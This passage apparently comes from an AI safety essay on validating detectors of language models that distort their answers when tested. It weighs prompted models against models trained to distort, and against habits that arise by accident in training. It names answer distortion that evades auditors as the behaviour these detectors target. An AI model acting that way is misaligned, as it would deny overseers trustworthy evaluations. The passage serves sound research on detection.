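A larger experiment of the same kind wouldn't close this gap. If a detector caught 30 out of 30 prompted models, researchers could be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of models prompted that way. That figure wouldn't apply to trained models, which come from a different population. Psychologists face the same problem when they use volunteers who fake on instruction to predict how real applicants will behave.

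Researchers could get closer by training some models to distort their answers in known ways and asking auditors to find them among ordinary models. The results would still depend on the distortions they chose, and a habit that arose by accident in ordinary training might look different. It could even be easier to detect, since nothing would have shaped it to avoid the test. Prompted cases remain useful for ruling out detectors, because if a method misses a model following one plain instruction, there is little reason to expect it to catch subtler distortion.
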